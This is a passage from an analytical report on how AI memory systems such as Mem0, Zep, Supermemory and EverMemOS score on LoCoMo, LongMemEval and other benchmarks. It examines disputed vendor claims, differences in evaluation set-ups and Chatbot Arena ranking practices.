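Eight independent tries, each with only a 41% chance of being right, would include at least one right answer 98.6% of the time. The errors of Supermemory's variants surely overlapped, so the variants must have been better than that on average. A second run suggests that they were much better. Twelve variants answered, and another model combined their answers into a single reply, which was right 97.2% of the time. This score is only seven questions lower, and it is a fairer measure because a user would also receive one reply. The two runs used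 different sets of variants, so the seven-question difference does not show exactly how much the lenient marking added.

If both results are genuine, most of the improvement over the company's product came from somewhere else. It may have come from a close fit to the test, since the six kinds of extracted fact largely follow LongMemEval's question types and the specialised prompts target the counting and date questions that many systems fail. It may also have come from extra computation, since each question took at least eleven calls to a language model. But Supermemory, in its note calling the post a parody, did not state whether the runs took place as described, so neither figure is good evidence about memory.

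### The parody and the product

Supermemory later added a note at the top of the post, calling it a parody and a "social experiment" meant to create a new standard for reporting the quality of memory systems. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The company had released an open-source framework for comparing memory systems in December 2025, according to its *Catch up with our UNFORGETTABLE Launch Week*. In the post, Supermemory stated the marking rule openly and promised to release everything in "exactly 11 days", close to April Fools' Day, as "a spectacle for all of you to see".

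But readers took the post seriously. lin-guanguo's report, dated two days after publication, treats the system as a research prototype and doesn't mention a parody. According to Nunchi AI, a competitor, the post had gone viral before Supermemory relabelled it. Nothing Supermemory published beforehand shows whether it had planned the joke, but it gained attention in either case.

In the post, Supermemory reported about 85% for its actual product on the same benchmark, about 14 points below the headline score. This matches two results in its later evaluation report, 84.6% with GPT-5 writing the answers and 85.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. lin-guanguo lists 81.6% for the product.

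Supermemory's later report, published in May 2026, makes the same kind of comparison that MemPalace had withdrawn a month earlier. It leads with a score of 97%, labelled "Recall@20 with aggregation", and compares this with end-to-end accuracy of 71.2% for Zep and 60.2% for a full-context baseline.

The report then repeats the 97% in a table of judged answers, as the product's result with GPT-4o. That would put GPT-4o twelve points ahead of the much stronger GPT-5 with the same memory system. The 97% also includes a score of 95% on preference questions, which cannot be a simple share of right answers, because LongMemEval has 30 such questions, and 28 right answers would be 93% and 29 would be 97%. An average of partial recall could come to 95%, so the row probably measures retrieval, though an average over several runs would also explain the 95%. Supermemory's *Research* (2026), a summary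 page, also leads with recall, at 95% for the top 15 results.

The company's reporting has since improved. Supermemory (2026) reports scores of 94.0% on LongMemEval with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 91.4% with gpt-6.2-sol for its November runs. Its detailed tables list the answering model, the amount of text sent to it, and the source and date of each score. Readers can also open every question.

The comparison with rivals is still uneven because their scores come from older answering models. Zep scored 71.2% in January 2025 using GPT-4o. Mem0's latest version scored 93.4%, three questions behind Supermemory, whose own score moved by 13 questions when the answering model changed.

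### Intent, disclosure and correction

Supermemory was more open when it announced its score. Anyone who read the whole post would learn how it turned eight tries into one score, and the introduction said that the system it tested was not its product. MemPalace was more candid in its notes, which identified the three questions and the fault, but these were in a technical file that few people who saw the launch post would open.

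Penfield infers that whoever reviewed that file knew the scores were inflated and published them anyway. That follows only if the same people read the notes and approved the post, which Penfield does not establish. MemPalace is free, so its developers stood to gain attention rather than sales. Supermemory had a product to sell, and it says it meant the opposite of what it wrote, which is harder to test than a claim to have made an ordinary mistake.

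MemPalace handled correction better than Supermemory. It kept a dated public record, gave a reason for each change and replaced the disputed scores with lower ones. Supermemory added its note but left the title, the 99% and the claims about a breakthrough unchanged below it. Weeks later, Dey and Viradecha listed the 99% as an ordinary result without mentioning that the company had disowned it.

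## The dispute between Mem0 and Zep over LoCoMo

MemPalace and Supermemory chose how to test their own systems. A company that ranks itself against rivals must also install and configure their products. Mem0 did this with Zep's product in 2025, and Zep objected. The product ended up with LoCoMo scores of 58%, 66%, 75% and 84%.

### The exchange

In their April 2025 paper, Chhikara and colleagues reported that Mem0 scored higher than every other memory system they tested. The basic version of Mem0 scored 66.88%, a version that also stores relationships as a graph scored 68.44%, and Zep scored 65.99%. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and each score is the average of ten runs. The paper describes the judge as a "more capable" model, but Hebb Mind identifies it as GPT-4o mini too.

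Chhikara and colleagues also criticised Zep's design. Its graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, over 20 times as many as the conversation itself. Searches made just after loading often failed, but the same searches worked better several hours later.

Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. According to Zep, Mem0 gave both speakers the role of user, although that part of the product is designed for one user and one assistant. Zep also said that Mem0 put dates in the message text instead of the field that Zep's product reads, and ran searches one after another instead of in parallel.

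According to Atlan, a data-management company that compares the two products on its website, Zep first claimed 84%, Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, and Zep then answered with 75.14%. Deshraj Yadav, a co-founder of Mem0 and co-author of its paper, posted the recalculation on Zep's GitHub page. He objected that Zep had counted the adversarial questions, which both companies said they had excluded. Zep added a correction to its article admitting a calculation error, and now claims to beat Mem0's best version by 10% in relative terms, a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

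### What can be checked

Arithmetic supports Mem0's objection to Zep's 84% score. A score of 58.44% on the 1,540 answerable questions is 900 right answers. Zep would have needed 768 more to score 84% on all 1,986 questions, but only 446 questions are adversarial. It would have needed 394 more to score 84% on 1,540 questions, which is fewer than 446. If the two scores come from similar answers, Zep probably counted its right answers to adversarial questions but left those questions out of the number asked.

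The corrected score does not contain this mistake. Memobase, the maker of another memory system, reprints Zep's result for each category. Some column headings are mixed up, but the percentages match whole numbers of questions: 671 of 841 single-hop, 212 of 321 temporal, 209 of 282 multi-hop and 65 of 96 open-domain. These add up to 1,157 out of 1,540, or 75.1%. The remaining gap between 58.44% and 75.14% must therefore come from how each company ran the test.

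Both companies published test code, so anyone can check how Mem0 passed roles and dates to Zep. Measuring how much this mattered would take a new run, but the category scores give some indication. Zep's own run got about 141 more questions right than Mem0's run of Zep, and about 54 of these were temporal. Temporal questions are 21% of the test but account for 38% of the gain, which fits Zep's complaint about dates. Something else must explain the other 87, such as the confused roles or a different answer prompt. Mem0 may also have started some searches before Zep had finished processing the conversations. Running searches one at a time affects only speed, so it cannot explain the low accuracy.

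Dates also matter for Mem0's best-known claim, a 26% improvement over ChatGPT's built-in memory. This figure is also relative, since Mem0 scored 66.88% and ChatGPT's memory scored 52.90%. Half of the difference comes from temporal questions, on which ChatGPT's memory scored 21.71%. Chhikara and colleagues explain that most of the memories ChatGPT generated had no timestamps, even though the prompt included instructions to add them.

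Hebb Mind mentions a further rebuttal, in which Mem0 accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0's product. Such a misconfiguration would not affect Zep's comparison, because Zep took all its Mem0 scores from Mem0's paper.

### Other scores for the same products

Other developers have since published their own scores for these products. *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory system from the company EverMind and reports that the system scored 9.2% higher than Zep in relative terms, which puts Zep at about 85%. *Memori* (2026), from Memori Labs, compares the company's product with Zep, LangMem (a memory library for the LangGraph agent framework) and Mem0, and names GPT-4.1-mini as both the answering model and the judge. Wizwand's *Overall reasoning performance on LoCoMo (test)* collects results from research papers.

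Two further sources tested a full-context baseline, in which the model receives the whole conversation instead of using a memory system. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this baseline with a system built on Mem0, and *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) ran it on 100 questions. The table also includes the companies' latest claims, from Zep's *Agent memory built for production* and Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard*. A dash means the source does not state the model.

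| System | Score | Answering model | Judge | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 65.99% | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Zep | 84% (withdrawn) | – | – | Zep, 2025, cited by Atlan |
| Zep | 58.44% | – | – | Mem0, 2025, cited by Atlan |
| Zep | 75.14% | – | – | Zep, 2025 |
| Zep | ≈85% | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of three | Hu and colleagues, January 2026 |
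| Zep | 61.6% | GPT-4.1-mini | – | Wizwand, January 2026 |
| Zep | 79.09% | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Memori Labs, 2026 |
| Zep | 94.7% | – | – | Zep, 2026 |
| Mem0 | 66.88% | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Mem0 | 66.3% | GPT-4.1-mini | – | Wizwand, January 2026 |
| Mem0 | 62.47% | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Memori Labs, 2026 |
| Mem0 | 57.68% | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, March 2026 |
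| Mem0 | 92.5% | – | – | Mem0, 2026 |
| LangMem | 58.10% | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 |
| LangMem | 73.4% | GPT-4.1-mini | – | Wizwand, January 2026 |
| LangMem | 78.05% | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Memori Labs, 2026 |
| Full context | 72.90% | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Full context | 80.6% | GPT-4.1-mini | – | Wizwand, January 2026 |
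| Full context | 87.52% | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Memori Labs, 2026 |
| Full context | 92.85% | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, March 2026 |
| Full context | 89.00% | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, November 2026 |

Zep's scores, excluding the withdrawn 84%, span 36 points. Some of this spread could be real improvement, since both Zep and Mem0 changed their products between 2025 and 2026. But Zep's scores differ by about 24 points even among the three tests from early 2026 that used the same answering model.

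The companies advertise much smaller differences. In Mem0's paper, the basic version of Mem0 led Zep by 0.9 points, or about 14 questions, and the graph version led by 2.5. Memori Labs claims a lead of 2.9 points over Zep, and Zep now claims 3.1 over Mem0. The order also changes between tests. Mem0 is nearly 5 points ahead of Zep in Wizwand's figures and almost 17 behind in Memori Labs'. The margins of about ±0.2 that Mem0 and Zep report with their scores cover only repeated runs of one set-up, so they leave out most of this variation.

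Some of these scores are probably copies of older ones. Mem0's leaderboard contrasts Zep's claim of 94.7% with 75.1% in "third-party tests" by ByteRover, another vendor. But 75.1% is Zep's own corrected score from 2025, and ByteRover's figure for Mem0, 66.9%, matches Mem0's paper, so ByteRover may have tested neither product. Zep says its latest comparison used the same answer prompts and judge for both products, which would make it fairer than the earlier ones. However, its Mem0 score of 91.6% and token count of 6,956 are identical to the figures Mem0 published in April 2026, so Zep probably ran only its own product.

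Memori Labs compares category scores that cover different questions. When weighted by number of questions, its own category scores add up to its reported overall score only if its "multi-hop" column covers 282 questions, but its rivals' scores add up to theirs only if that column covers the 321 temporal questions. Memori Labs claims to lead on multi-hop questions, with 72.70% against Zep's 69.16%, but Zep scored 79.43% on the same 282 questions.

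AutoMem's *Agent Memory in 2026* notes that LangMem's developers have not published a LoCoMo score. LangMem's three scores on the benchmark all come from tests that someone else set up.

### The full conversation beats the memory systems

In Mem0's own paper, the best result came from using no memory system. GPT-4o mini scored 72.90% when it received the whole conversation with each question, answering about 69 more questions correctly than Mem0's graph version did. Zep used this result to argue that LoCoMo doesn't test memory hard enough. Providing the whole conversation also scored highest in Wizwand's and Memori Labs' figures.

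Some models now accept a million tokens or more, so they can take a whole LoCoMo conversation as input. A memory system can lose details that the full conversation contains. In one of Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's LongMemEval examples, a user went from two yoga classes a week to three, but the Mem0-based system retrieved only the older fact and answered "twice a week".

Later systems have roughly caught up with full context. *User as Code* (2026) tested every system on 600 LoCoMo questions, with Gemini 3 Flash as both the answering model and the judge. Its own memory system was statistically tied with full context, and both beat the other memory systems. On conversations this short, matching full context shows that a system loses little of what the questions ask about, but not that a user with so short a history needs a memory system.

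### Letta's test with files

Letta, whose team created the memory system MemGPT, tried a simpler method. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), it put each conversation into a file and gave GPT-4o mini tools for searching it by meaning or by exact text. The model had to begin with a search, but it could write its own queries and keep searching until it was ready to answer. For a question about how Calvin stays motivated when faced with setbacks, it might search for "Calvin motivation setbacks". The agent scored 74.0%, against 68.5% for Mem0's graph version.

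Letta concluded that an agent's ability to use its search tools matters more than whether its memory is stored in a graph or a database. It argues that models handle files well because their training data contains many examples of file operations. It also considers LoCoMo a test of retrieval rather than of how an agent manages its memory.

Letta's software automatically indexed the files for search by meaning, so they were not entirely plain. Letta also sells a platform for building agents, so it gains if buyers believe the agent matters more than the memory product. It compared its own run with a score from Mem0's paper, and its lead of 5.5 points is well within the variation in the table. The result is still good evidence that a system can reach the scores of 2025 without extracting facts or building a graph.

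Letta also complained that Mem0 had published LoCoMo results for MemGPT without explaining how it ran the system. Mem0 may not have run it. In the Mem0 paper, Chhikara and colleagues list MemGPT among methods that others had already benchmarked, and they report only word-overlap scores for it, not an accuracy score from an LLM judge.

### EverMemOS and where the points come from

Hu and colleagues report 93.05% for EverMemOS on LoCoMo. In *EverMemOS Redefines Efficiency in AI Memory*, an announcement carried by StorageNewsletter, EverMind claimed that the system outperformed giving the model the full conversation, while using far fewer tokens. In a comparison that used the same answer prompt for both, the full conversation scored 92.62% and EverMemOS 92.32%, a difference of about five questions. Both scores are close to the 93.6% ceiling set by errors in LoCoMo's answer key, so neither method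 could have scored much higher.

Both the memory and the answer prompt affected the scores. Hu and colleagues tested the memory's effect by removing parts of it while keeping the prompts and the model fixed.

| What the model received | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.52% |
| Passages retrieved from the raw conversation | 81.82% |
| Passages rewritten as short accounts of events | 89.16% |
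| The same accounts, grouped by theme | 93.05% |

Without any memory, the model got about eight questions right, so the prompt was not supplying the facts. Rewriting and grouping the memories added 11 points over searching the raw conversation. Together with the full-context result, this suggests that EverMemOS finds information an ordinary search misses, which brings the score up to the level the model reaches when it reads the whole conversation.

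Full-context runs use no memory system, so their scores, which range from 73% to 93%, show how much the rest of the set-up contributes. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave the same conversations to two models and used the same judge for both. GPT-5-mini scored 92.85% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.69%, so the answering model alone made a difference of 11 points. The two full-context runs with GPT-4.1-mini differ by 7 points, probably because of their prompts and judges. A company that changed its model, prompt and memory together could gain 20 points even if the memory contributed nothing.

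Hebb Mind suspects this happened with Mem0's 91.6%. When it marked its own answers with Mem0's lenient judge prompt, its score rose by only 4.1 points, to 77.9%. It attributes much of the remaining gap to Mem0's seven-step answer prompt. But it did not try that prompt on its own system, and Mem0 had also changed how it extracts and searches for facts, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

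A third party who tried to reproduce EverMemOS's result got only 38.38%, one of several failed reproductions of vendors' scores that Penfield Labs lists. This shows that someone who installs the system may get far less from it than the published score suggests. It does not prove that the published score was false, because a reproduction can fail for other reasons. For example, another user got about 20% from Mem0's public test code, and Hebb Mind reports that this happened because the platform had stamped the memories with the current date instead of the dates in the conversations.

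### Equal accuracy at a lower cost

The usual reply to the full-context result is that memory systems exist to save tokens and time, so large savings are a real gain if accuracy stays nearly as high. Mem0's 2025 figures support this. Mem0 reported that full context used about 26,000 tokens per question, while its own system used 1,764, or 7% as many. The median response time was 0.7 seconds with Mem0 and 9.9 seconds with full context. For a chatbot that has to respond at once, that speed could well be worth losing 6 points of accuracy.

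The saving has shrunk as scores have risen. The table's last column uses Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's average of about 16,000 tokens per conversation.

| System | LoCoMo score | Tokens retrieved per question | Share of an average conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | 66.9% | 1,764 | 11% |
| Mem0, April 2026 | 91.6% | 6,956 | 44% |
| Zep, earlier settings | 62–83% | up to 2,297 | up to 14% |
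| Zep, 2026 | 94.7% | 5,760 | 36% |
| Memori, 2026 | 81.95% | 1,294 | 8% |

Both companies scored in the 90s while retrieving much more text. Across Zep's earlier settings, which Mem0 reprints, its score rose from 62% to 83% as it retrieved more. Mem0 itself calls accuracy without a token budget "a half-finished score." Retrieving more is a reasonable way to improve accuracy, but on conversations this short it also brings a system closer to the full-context baseline it is supposed to replace.

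Counting tokens per question also leaves out the cost of building the memory. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit included it, along with the 90% discount that model providers give when the same text is sent again soon. The memory system became cheaper than full context at the 13th question for a history of 30,000 tokens and at the 10th for 100,000. By their formula, a history of LoCoMo's average length would break even at roughly two dozen questions. In their test, the memory system's accuracy was 57.68%, compared with 92.85% for full context, though they tested only one configuration of Mem0, with a small model extracting the facts.

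The discount depends on questions arriving close together. Someone who returns to a chatbot after several weeks would probably pay full price for the history, and by the same formula the memory system would then be cheaper from the second question. Memory systems are therefore most likely to save money when people use them occasionally over a long period and when histories are much longer than LoCoMo's.

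## Whether high scores carry over to other tests of memory

If LoCoMo and LongMemEval scores track memory, a system that does well on them should also do well on other memory tests, including ones its developer didn't choose. A system that does much worse elsewhere may have had an inflated score, for example because its developer tuned it on the test questions. But the second test may also measure something else, such as the ability to plan a trip, or the set-ups may differ. Vendors' conflicting LoCoMo scores show that changing the answering model, prompt and retrieval settings can move a score by 20 points or more. The most useful evidence therefore comes from studies that run several systems under one set-up.

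### The same systems on several benchmarks

The broadest of these studies is *HEAMS*, which researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, published in November 2026 with funding from Mozilla. They compared three existing memory systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2) with their own prototype, MilaMem, and two baselines. One baseline had no memory, and the other, called in-context, put the most recent part of the history into the prompt, up to a fixed length. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the answers in every run, and each memory system could return ten items per search.

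The researchers used LoCoMo's answerable questions, LongMemEval and three less familiar benchmarks. BEAM has 20 questions about each of its conversations, which come in several lengths. STALE tests whether a system recognises that a fact is out of date. Evo-Memory gives the model a series of exam questions and programming-style tasks, and tests whether remembering earlier ones helps with later ones.

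| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM 100K | BEAM 500K | BEAM 1M | STALE | Evo-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 80.4% |
| In-context | 93.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 31.4% | 29.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 80.7% |
| MilaMem | 81.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 80.9% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
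| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 81.4% |

The four memory systems, excluding the baselines, ranked in nearly the same order on every test of recall. On LoCoMo the order was HippoRAG, MilaMem, Mem0, Letta. The order was the same on STALE and the 500,000-token version of BEAM, and on each of the other three recall tests only one neighbouring pair switched places. A random ordering of four systems would come this close to LoCoMo's only one time in six. This is good evidence that LoCoMo scores can carry over when one team runs every system in the same way.

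Some of this stability may come from the settings, which also stayed the same from test to test. Each system supplied ten items, which were short facts for Mem0 but whole sessions for HippoRAG, so on LoCoMo the answering model processed about 1,200 tokens per question with Mem0 and 9,500 with HippoRAG. The researchers also ran each system only once and did not check their judge, GPT-4o mini, against human graders.

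The scores carried over much less well than the ranking. Every memory system scored at least 25 points lower on STALE than on LoCoMo, and Letta scored 74% on LoCoMo but 36% on STALE. A buyer can therefore use LoCoMo to help choose between two systems, but not to predict how often either will be right about facts that have changed.

The in-context baseline came first on LoCoMo and STALE but last among the set-ups with memory on LongMemEval and the two longer versions of BEAM. On LoCoMo it got 1,445 of 1,540 questions right, four more than a strict reading of the faulty answer key allows, probably because the judge also received the supporting evidence. On BEAM's million-token conversations, the model processed only about 122,000 tokens per question, so it did not see most of the history. LoCoMo's conversations are too short to reveal this weakness.

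Memory made almost no difference on Evo-Memory. Compared with the model without memory, the best set-up solved 11 more of the 828 tasks and Mem0 solved four fewer. The model could already solve about 80% of the tasks on its own, and remembering other exam questions added little. The small gain isn't evidence that the LoCoMo scores were inflated, because these tasks depend on ability the model has without a memory system.

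### Mem0's independent and advertised scores

Supermemory's comparison of vendors lists Mem0's latest version at 93.4% on LongMemEval, while *HEAMS* reports 71.0% for Mem0, 22 points lower. On LoCoMo, Mem0 claims 92.5%, and *HEAMS* reports 81.2%. The scores in each pair come from the same benchmark, so the gaps must come from inflated scores or differences in set-up rather than differences in what the tests measure.

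Several differences in set-up would lower Mem0's score in the independent run. Mem0's April 2026 LoCoMo run retrieved 6,956 tokens per question, while the answering model in the independent run processed less than a fifth of that in total for each question. That model also answered with its reasoning turned off. *HEAMS* used its own answer prompt and connected Mem0 through an adapter. It describes the design in Mem0's 2025 paper, so it may not have tested the version behind the newest claims. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is less likely to have lowered the score, since it accepted many vague answers in the Penfield Labs audit.

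If Mem0's developers had tuned the memory itself to well-known benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, Mem0 should do relatively better on those than on others, even when every system is tested with the same set-up. There is a hint of this in the comparison with MilaMem, where Mem0 was within about 2 points on LoCoMo and LongMemEval but 6 to 12 points behind on BEAM and STALE. The comparison with HippoRAG is less suggestive, because Mem0 trailed it by 8 points on both LoCoMo and STALE and matched it only on LongMemEval. Mem0's developers also advertise a BEAM score, so they had a reason to tune for that benchmark too. A simpler explanation is that the short facts Mem0 extracts are enough to answer many LongMemEval questions but leave out details needed for BEAM.

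The effect of tuning the answer prompt would not show up in these comparisons, because every system received the same prompt. To separate that effect from the other differences, someone would have to run Mem0's own configuration with both prompts.

### Deleting, correcting and reporting memories

*HEAMS* also tested whether systems forget something when a user asks them to. MilaMem complied with 47% of requests and Letta with 19%, while Mem0 and HippoRAG complied with none. Mem0 scored zero because the test's adapter did not give access to Mem0's deletion function. HippoRAG could delete a passage only when it received the exact text, so an ordinary request had no effect.

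The systems did even worse when the user corrected one fact and the question was about another fact that depended on it. No system succeeded on more than 6 of 164 questions, and the in-context baseline, which keeps the correction word for word, succeeded on one. Failure to store the correction therefore can't be the main problem. The model also has to work out what else the correction changes, and the judge fails any reply that hedges or mentions both the old and new values.

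In a third test, which is more directly about honesty, the user asks what the memory contains on some topic, and a judge checks that the reply is complete, gives the source of each memory and adds nothing invented. Scores ranged from 66% for Letta to 84% for the in-context baseline, and the four memory systems ranked in the same order as on LongMemEval. Only Letta's score was clearly different from the others, but there was no sign that systems with better recall were worse at reporting what they had stored.

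Privacy followed the opposite pattern. HippoRAG, the most accurate system on BEAM, disclosed something it should have withheld in 72% of message-writing tasks, more than any other system. Good retrieval makes both useful and private facts easier to find, and a recall benchmark rewards finding facts without penalizing the disclosure of private ones.

### When memory has to guide actions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory through tasks instead of questions. Each of its 701 tasks has several parts that an agent completes in separate sessions, and later parts depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent buys a compact soundbar and then has to choose a television wall mount. The instructions pair compact soundbars with articulating mounts. An agent that searched its history by keyword failed to retrieve the word "compact" and bought an incompatible mount, while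 one with the whole history chose correctly.

Du reports that models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena. The MemoryArena paper itself reports far lower success rates, from 12% to 23% across 12 set-ups, averaged over five types of task. Physics has only 20 tasks but counts for a fifth of that average. If every task counted equally, the range would be about 3% to 11%. Du also writes that replacing an active memory system with long context lowered completion from over 80% to about 45%, but in the MemoryArena paper, long context did about as well as the memory systems overall.

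This table shows five of the set-ups, all with GPT-5.1-mini as the agent. No set-up completed a travel plan for the whole group, so the travel column gives the share of travellers' constraints that the plans met.

| Source of earlier information | Shopping | Travel constraints | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 1% | 52% | 6% | 26% | 45% | 16% |
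| Letta | 0% | 35% | 16% | 13% | 45% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 19% | 25% | 14% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 45% | 28% | 23% | 45% | 19% |
| Search by meaning | 0% | 50% | 23% | 32% | 60% | 23% |

He and colleagues describe existing systems as nearly saturating LoCoMo, but they did not run LoCoMo themselves. The supposed fall in scores therefore comes from comparing their results with scores from other people's set-ups. In the *HEAMS* runs, Mem0 scored 81% on LoCoMo and Letta scored 74%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

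Most of the difficulty also lies outside memory, since the agent failed most tasks even with nearly ideal memory. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave the agent the correct results of all earlier parts of the task, with short notes on how to carry out the work. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics and from 6% to 11% in web search, but only to about 3% in shopping and 5% in travel.

Some of the web searches also have a problem that a more accurate memory of earlier answers would not fix. One first asked the agent to identify a person whose B.A. came from a different university than their postgraduate degrees. The agent chose Barack Obama, who fits, and kept that answer even after several more clues pointed to someone else.

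Scores also depend heavily on the agent. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran MemoryArena's travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and every memory method met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints. With such a weak agent, the test can't distinguish good memory from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 89% when He and colleagues gave it the whole history.

The same stronger model met only 15% of the constraints with Letta and 12% with the graph version of Mem0. The tasks and the agent stayed the same, so the loss of more than 70 points must come from the memory system or its connection to the agent. The connection probably contributed, since both systems had done better with the weaker GPT-5.1-mini, at 35% and 30%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a system with a respectable LoCoMo score can fail to supply what an agent needs.

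The advantage of returning the original text does carry over from the question-answering benchmarks. Plain searches of the raw history had higher average success than Letta and Mem0, which extract or rewrite information. In *HEAMS*, the two systems that return the original text, HippoRAG and MilaMem, also beat Letta and Mem0 on every test of recall. Wu and colleagues had found the same advantage on most LongMemEval questions.

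Comparing results across MemoryArena studies requires the same caution as comparing LoCoMo scores. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a study of the memory system MemoryLake, excludes a rival's published results from its baselines because they came from a different model and different evaluation settings.

### Invented memories

HaluMem, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, checks a system's stored memories as well as its final answers. It follows 20 invented users through changes in their jobs, health and tastes, with about 15,000 labelled facts and 3,467 questions. As traps, the conversations include false statements by the assistant that the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says that two friends, Linda and Mark, supported the user. The user then mentions Linda and Joseph, but a memory system stores Mark.

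These results are for the shorter version, which has about 160,000 tokens per user. GPT-4o wrote and marked all the answers. Zep offers no way to list what it stored from a session, so its first two entries are missing.

| System | Labelled facts stored | False claims stored | Updates made correctly | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 62% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
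| Zep | – | – | 47% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 16% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 26% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 5% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

MemOS had the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, but it stored more than half of the false claims. Memobase, which resisted the false claims best, captured by far the smallest share of the labelled facts. Resistance to false claims, like abstention, can therefore mislead when reported alone, because a system can do well on it while missing most of what it should store.

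Chen and colleagues also gave MemOS, Supermemory and Mem0 accuracy ratings of only about 60% across all stored memories. Accuracy was 86% to 90% among memories that matched a labelled fact but, by the paper's totals, only about 11% to 14% among the rest. The unmatched memories probably include many details that were true but irrelevant, so the systems did not necessarily invent the roughly 40% rated inaccurate.

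Several of the HaluMem researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, and MemTensor staff helped configure the competing systems. That configuration may have affected one result in particular. When the researchers lengthened each history to a million tokens by adding unrelated conversations, Mem0's share of right answers fell from 53% to 28%, and it stored only 3% of the labelled facts. In *HEAMS*, Mem0 lost only about 6 points between the shortest and longest versions of BEAM, so length alone does not seem to explain the larger drop in HaluMem. Either the unrelated material or something else in the HaluMem run caused Mem0 particular trouble.

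### Abstention

*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) tested Mem0, Engrama (a graph-based system) and a full-context baseline on 150 questions about five invented people. GPT-4o wrote the answers for all three. Forty of the questions contained a false premise, so the correct response was to abstain.

Mem0 abstained on all 40 questions, the full-context baseline on 39 and Engrama on 32. Mem0 also scored lowest on recalling simple facts, at 0.28, compared with 0.60 for Engrama and 0.73 for full context. It may have abstained every time mostly because it retrieved so little.

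The 100% refusal rate is also the opposite of the result in *REMem*, where Mem0 refused only 8% of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. The two tests used different prompts and different kinds of questions. Many of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions attribute one speaker's experience to the other, so a search finds a memory that matches everything except the name, whereas a search for a wholly invented premise may find nothing. Mem0's refusal rate therefore depends on the test, and a buyer would need to know how the system handles questions that almost match a memory as well as those that are completely invented.

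Acuña built Engrama, which is proprietary, but reports that full context beat it overall, 0.62 to 0.54. Mem0 scored 0.48. Abstention questions count for a quarter of the overall score, so a system that refused every question would get 0.25. Mem0's perfect result on these questions contributed more than half of its score. Without them, the totals would be 0.50 for full context, 0.45 for Engrama and 0.31 for Mem0.

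## Chatbot rankings, user ratings and learned reward models

Developers also optimise for measures other than memory benchmarks. The public ranks chatbots by voting for the replies they prefer, and companies train models on their users' ratings. Companies also use reward models, which are language models trained to predict such preferences and score replies automatically. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, treat benchmark scores and learned rewards as related versions of one measurement problem, although research on the two has mostly developed separately. Researchers studying rankings and rewards have also measured effects that vendors of memory systems rarely report, such as how far a score can rise through selection alone and when true quality starts to fall.

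### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their matches. On the scale that such ratings usually follow,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

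so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Visitors bring new prompts every day, so a company can't memorise the test as it could memorise LoCoMo. But the votes measure which reply people prefer, and a friendly or confident reply can win without being more accurate.

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version, which later came 32nd. The Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they updated their policies. Meta had called the entry an experimental chat version, much as Supermemory's post stated that its 99% came from a system other than its product, but customers could not use either of the systems that earned the advertised results.

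In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies prepare their Arena entries. They collected data on about 2 million contests and 243 models, and sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to look for models under temporary names. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test its variants side by side, publish the one it liked best and withdraw the rest.

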